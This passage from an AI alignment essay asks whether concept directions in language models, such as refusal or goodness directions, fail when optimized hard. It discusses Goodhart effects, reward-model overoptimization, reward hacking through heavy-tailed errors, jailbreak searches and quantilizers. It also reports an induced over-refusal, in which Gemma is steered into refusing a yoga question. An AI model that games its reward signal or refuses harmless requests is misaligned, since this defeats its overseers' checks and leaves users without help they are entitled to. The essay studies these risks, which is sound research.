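The problem would be less serious if the model already had a general feature for goodness that took novelty into account, because the contrast would then pick up that feature. Researchers could check by comparing the direction's readings for three descriptions: a rich and varied future, the same future with its best hour repeated forever, and an obviously terrible one. If the reading for the repetitive future were almost as high as for the varied one, the direction would have the flaw Yudkowsky describes.

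The direction may also pick up topic, tone or other kinds of good. An AI could then raise the reading by describing an outcome differently without improving it. The weights are probably wrong too, because they reflect how much the examples differ on each consideration, not how much people care about it. In the toy example, wrong weights alone did little damage unless they were far off.

More and clearer examples would not solve the problem of extremes. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who points out that moral systems agree on everyday cases because people built them to fit those cases. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Alexander suggests that, taken to the extreme, utilitarianism would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would mean everyone singing songs of praise inside giant cubes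 of semiprecious stone. We can't tell which of these futures, if either, a direction built from examples like charity and theft would favor.

Another problem with a harm direction is that the opposite of harmful is harmless, and a harmless outcome need not be good. An AI that brought about the future with the lowest harm reading might choose one in which nothing happens.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* provides the closest experimental example of pushing hard on such a direction. The researchers asked Gemma 7B to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, and it began with flexibility, strength and less back pain. When they added the refusal direction, it declined to list any, saying that yoga can be dangerous because some poses strain the body. This is true of some poses, but the model let a minor risk outweigh every reason to answer.

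The example is a weak test of fragility. The researchers added the average difference between harmful and harmless instructions, which moves a typical harmless request to about where harmful requests normally lie. The reading was therefore unusual for a question about yoga but not extreme for the model. The researchers also changed the reading themselves, and Gemma wrote a reply that fit it rather than searching for the reply or the outcome with the highest reading.

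### A gate and a maximized quantity

In these experiments, the model declines a request that produces a high enough activation along the refusal direction, and otherwise it answers. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the model plans its replies to make that activation as high or as low as possible.

A small error has very different effects in a gate and in a planner. A gate that misjudges one request in 43,000 gives a wrong reply about once in 43,000 requests. If a planner with the same error rate as the proxy above compares a million options, it will enormously overrate about 23 of them and choose one of those, because it picks the option it rates highest.

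The fragility argument therefore applies to a refusal direction only if someone trains or builds a system to optimize the direction's reading. Even then, a chatbot that maximized this reading would refuse everything, which would make it useless but not dangerous. The outcome would be much worse if a system with the power to reshape the world maximized a flawed reading of how good each future is.

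People who try to get past a chatbot's refusals search for wordings that it misjudges. This can lead to serious harm if the chatbot knows something dangerous. But the harm comes from what these users do with the answers, not from the chatbot steering the world toward a mistaken goal.

Grace argues that useful AI systems could remain closer to gates than to maximizers. A system made of a huge number of "if this, then do that" rules could reliably tidy a house without looking for strange new ways to make it tidier. Perfect maximization is also computationally impossible, so every real system falls short of it. If maximizers tend to cause damage whenever their goals are slightly off, customers have a reason to prefer milder systems. Grace accepts that people also have a reason to want systems that pursue goals by themselves, since these save them the work of deciding each step.

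### Pressure from training and planning

The main reply is that the optimization pressure could come from training even if the model itself never maximizes anything. Developers usually build a reward model by giving a language model a new output layer that computes one weighted sum of the final activation, which is essentially a reading along a direction. Reinforcement learning then trains a chatbot to give responses that get higher readings. Developers therefore already optimize readings on a large scale, though along an approval direction rather than the refusal direction.

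Both kinds of Goodhart failure occur in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. As optimization against the ordinary reward model continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models were more robust to optimization, which is some evidence that better proxies can be optimized further before true quality falls.

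To limit the pressure, developers commonly penalize a chatbot for moving far from its original output probabilities, but Kwa and colleagues show that this may fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The chatbot could raise its average score enormously by very occasionally producing an answer that the reward model scores far too highly, and this would hardly change its overall probabilities. Capping the score would prevent that failure. HARC, which trains directly on harmfulness and refusal readings, has a cap of this kind for harmful prompts, where its penalty on a reading disappears once the reading reaches a target.

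More autonomous systems could supply the pressure while they run, by comparing many plans and choosing the one with the highest reading. Whether they would look for plans with misleadingly high readings depends on what they are trying to achieve. A collector who loves old paintings doesn't look for the most convincing forgery, even though it would look just as good on the wall, because the collector wants a real one. An AI that cared about outcomes might likewise avoid plans it expected to mislead its judgment, while an AI that cared about the reading itself would welcome them. The first kind of AI is safer, but it still has to recognize a misleading plan. Caring about outcomes also doesn't protect it during training, when an outside procedure reinforces whatever scores well.

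On one view, the fragility problem is now a problem of robustness to adversarial inputs, which are inputs that a person or a search process has found because a model gets them wrong. Language models already answer most ordinary moral questions much as people do, so the worry is now that a powerful search will find the rare outcomes that a model rates as much better than they are, rather than that the model will leave out a value such as avoiding boredom.

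Cross and colleagues show that a proxy for human values can be accurate on typical cases and still lead to disaster. In one example, an AI controls two railroad switches, which have four possible combined settings. It agrees exactly with people about three of the settings but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. They also prove that when outcomes vary continuously, any test that allows even a tiny rate of disagreement will pass some disastrous proxy. They construct this proxy by adding a very narrow spike to the true values at the worst possible outcome. The proof doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a proxy, and Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. But training can produce networks with many errors of this general kind. Image classifiers, for example, can mislabel a photograph after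 changes too small for a person to notice.

This view also exposes a weakness in Grace's comparison with faces. A face generator produces typical faces, while an AI that pursues a goal looks for the option with the highest score, and the image that scores highest on a face detector may not look much like a face. Defenders of the comparison can answer that a system could instead use a model's concept of goodness to choose plans that are good but still fairly typical.

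Cross and colleagues recommend research on designs of this sort, including quantilizers, which choose at random from some top fraction of the options. With the proxy that overrates one option in 43,000, a quantilizer choosing from the top 1 percent would pick an overrated option only about 0.2 percent of the time, and its choices would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in true value. A maximizer with the same proxy would gain almost nothing. The quantilizer's safety depends on how bad the overrated options are and how often it chooses. If the overrated options were catastrophic instead of average, a quantilizer making 1,000 such choices would have about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one.
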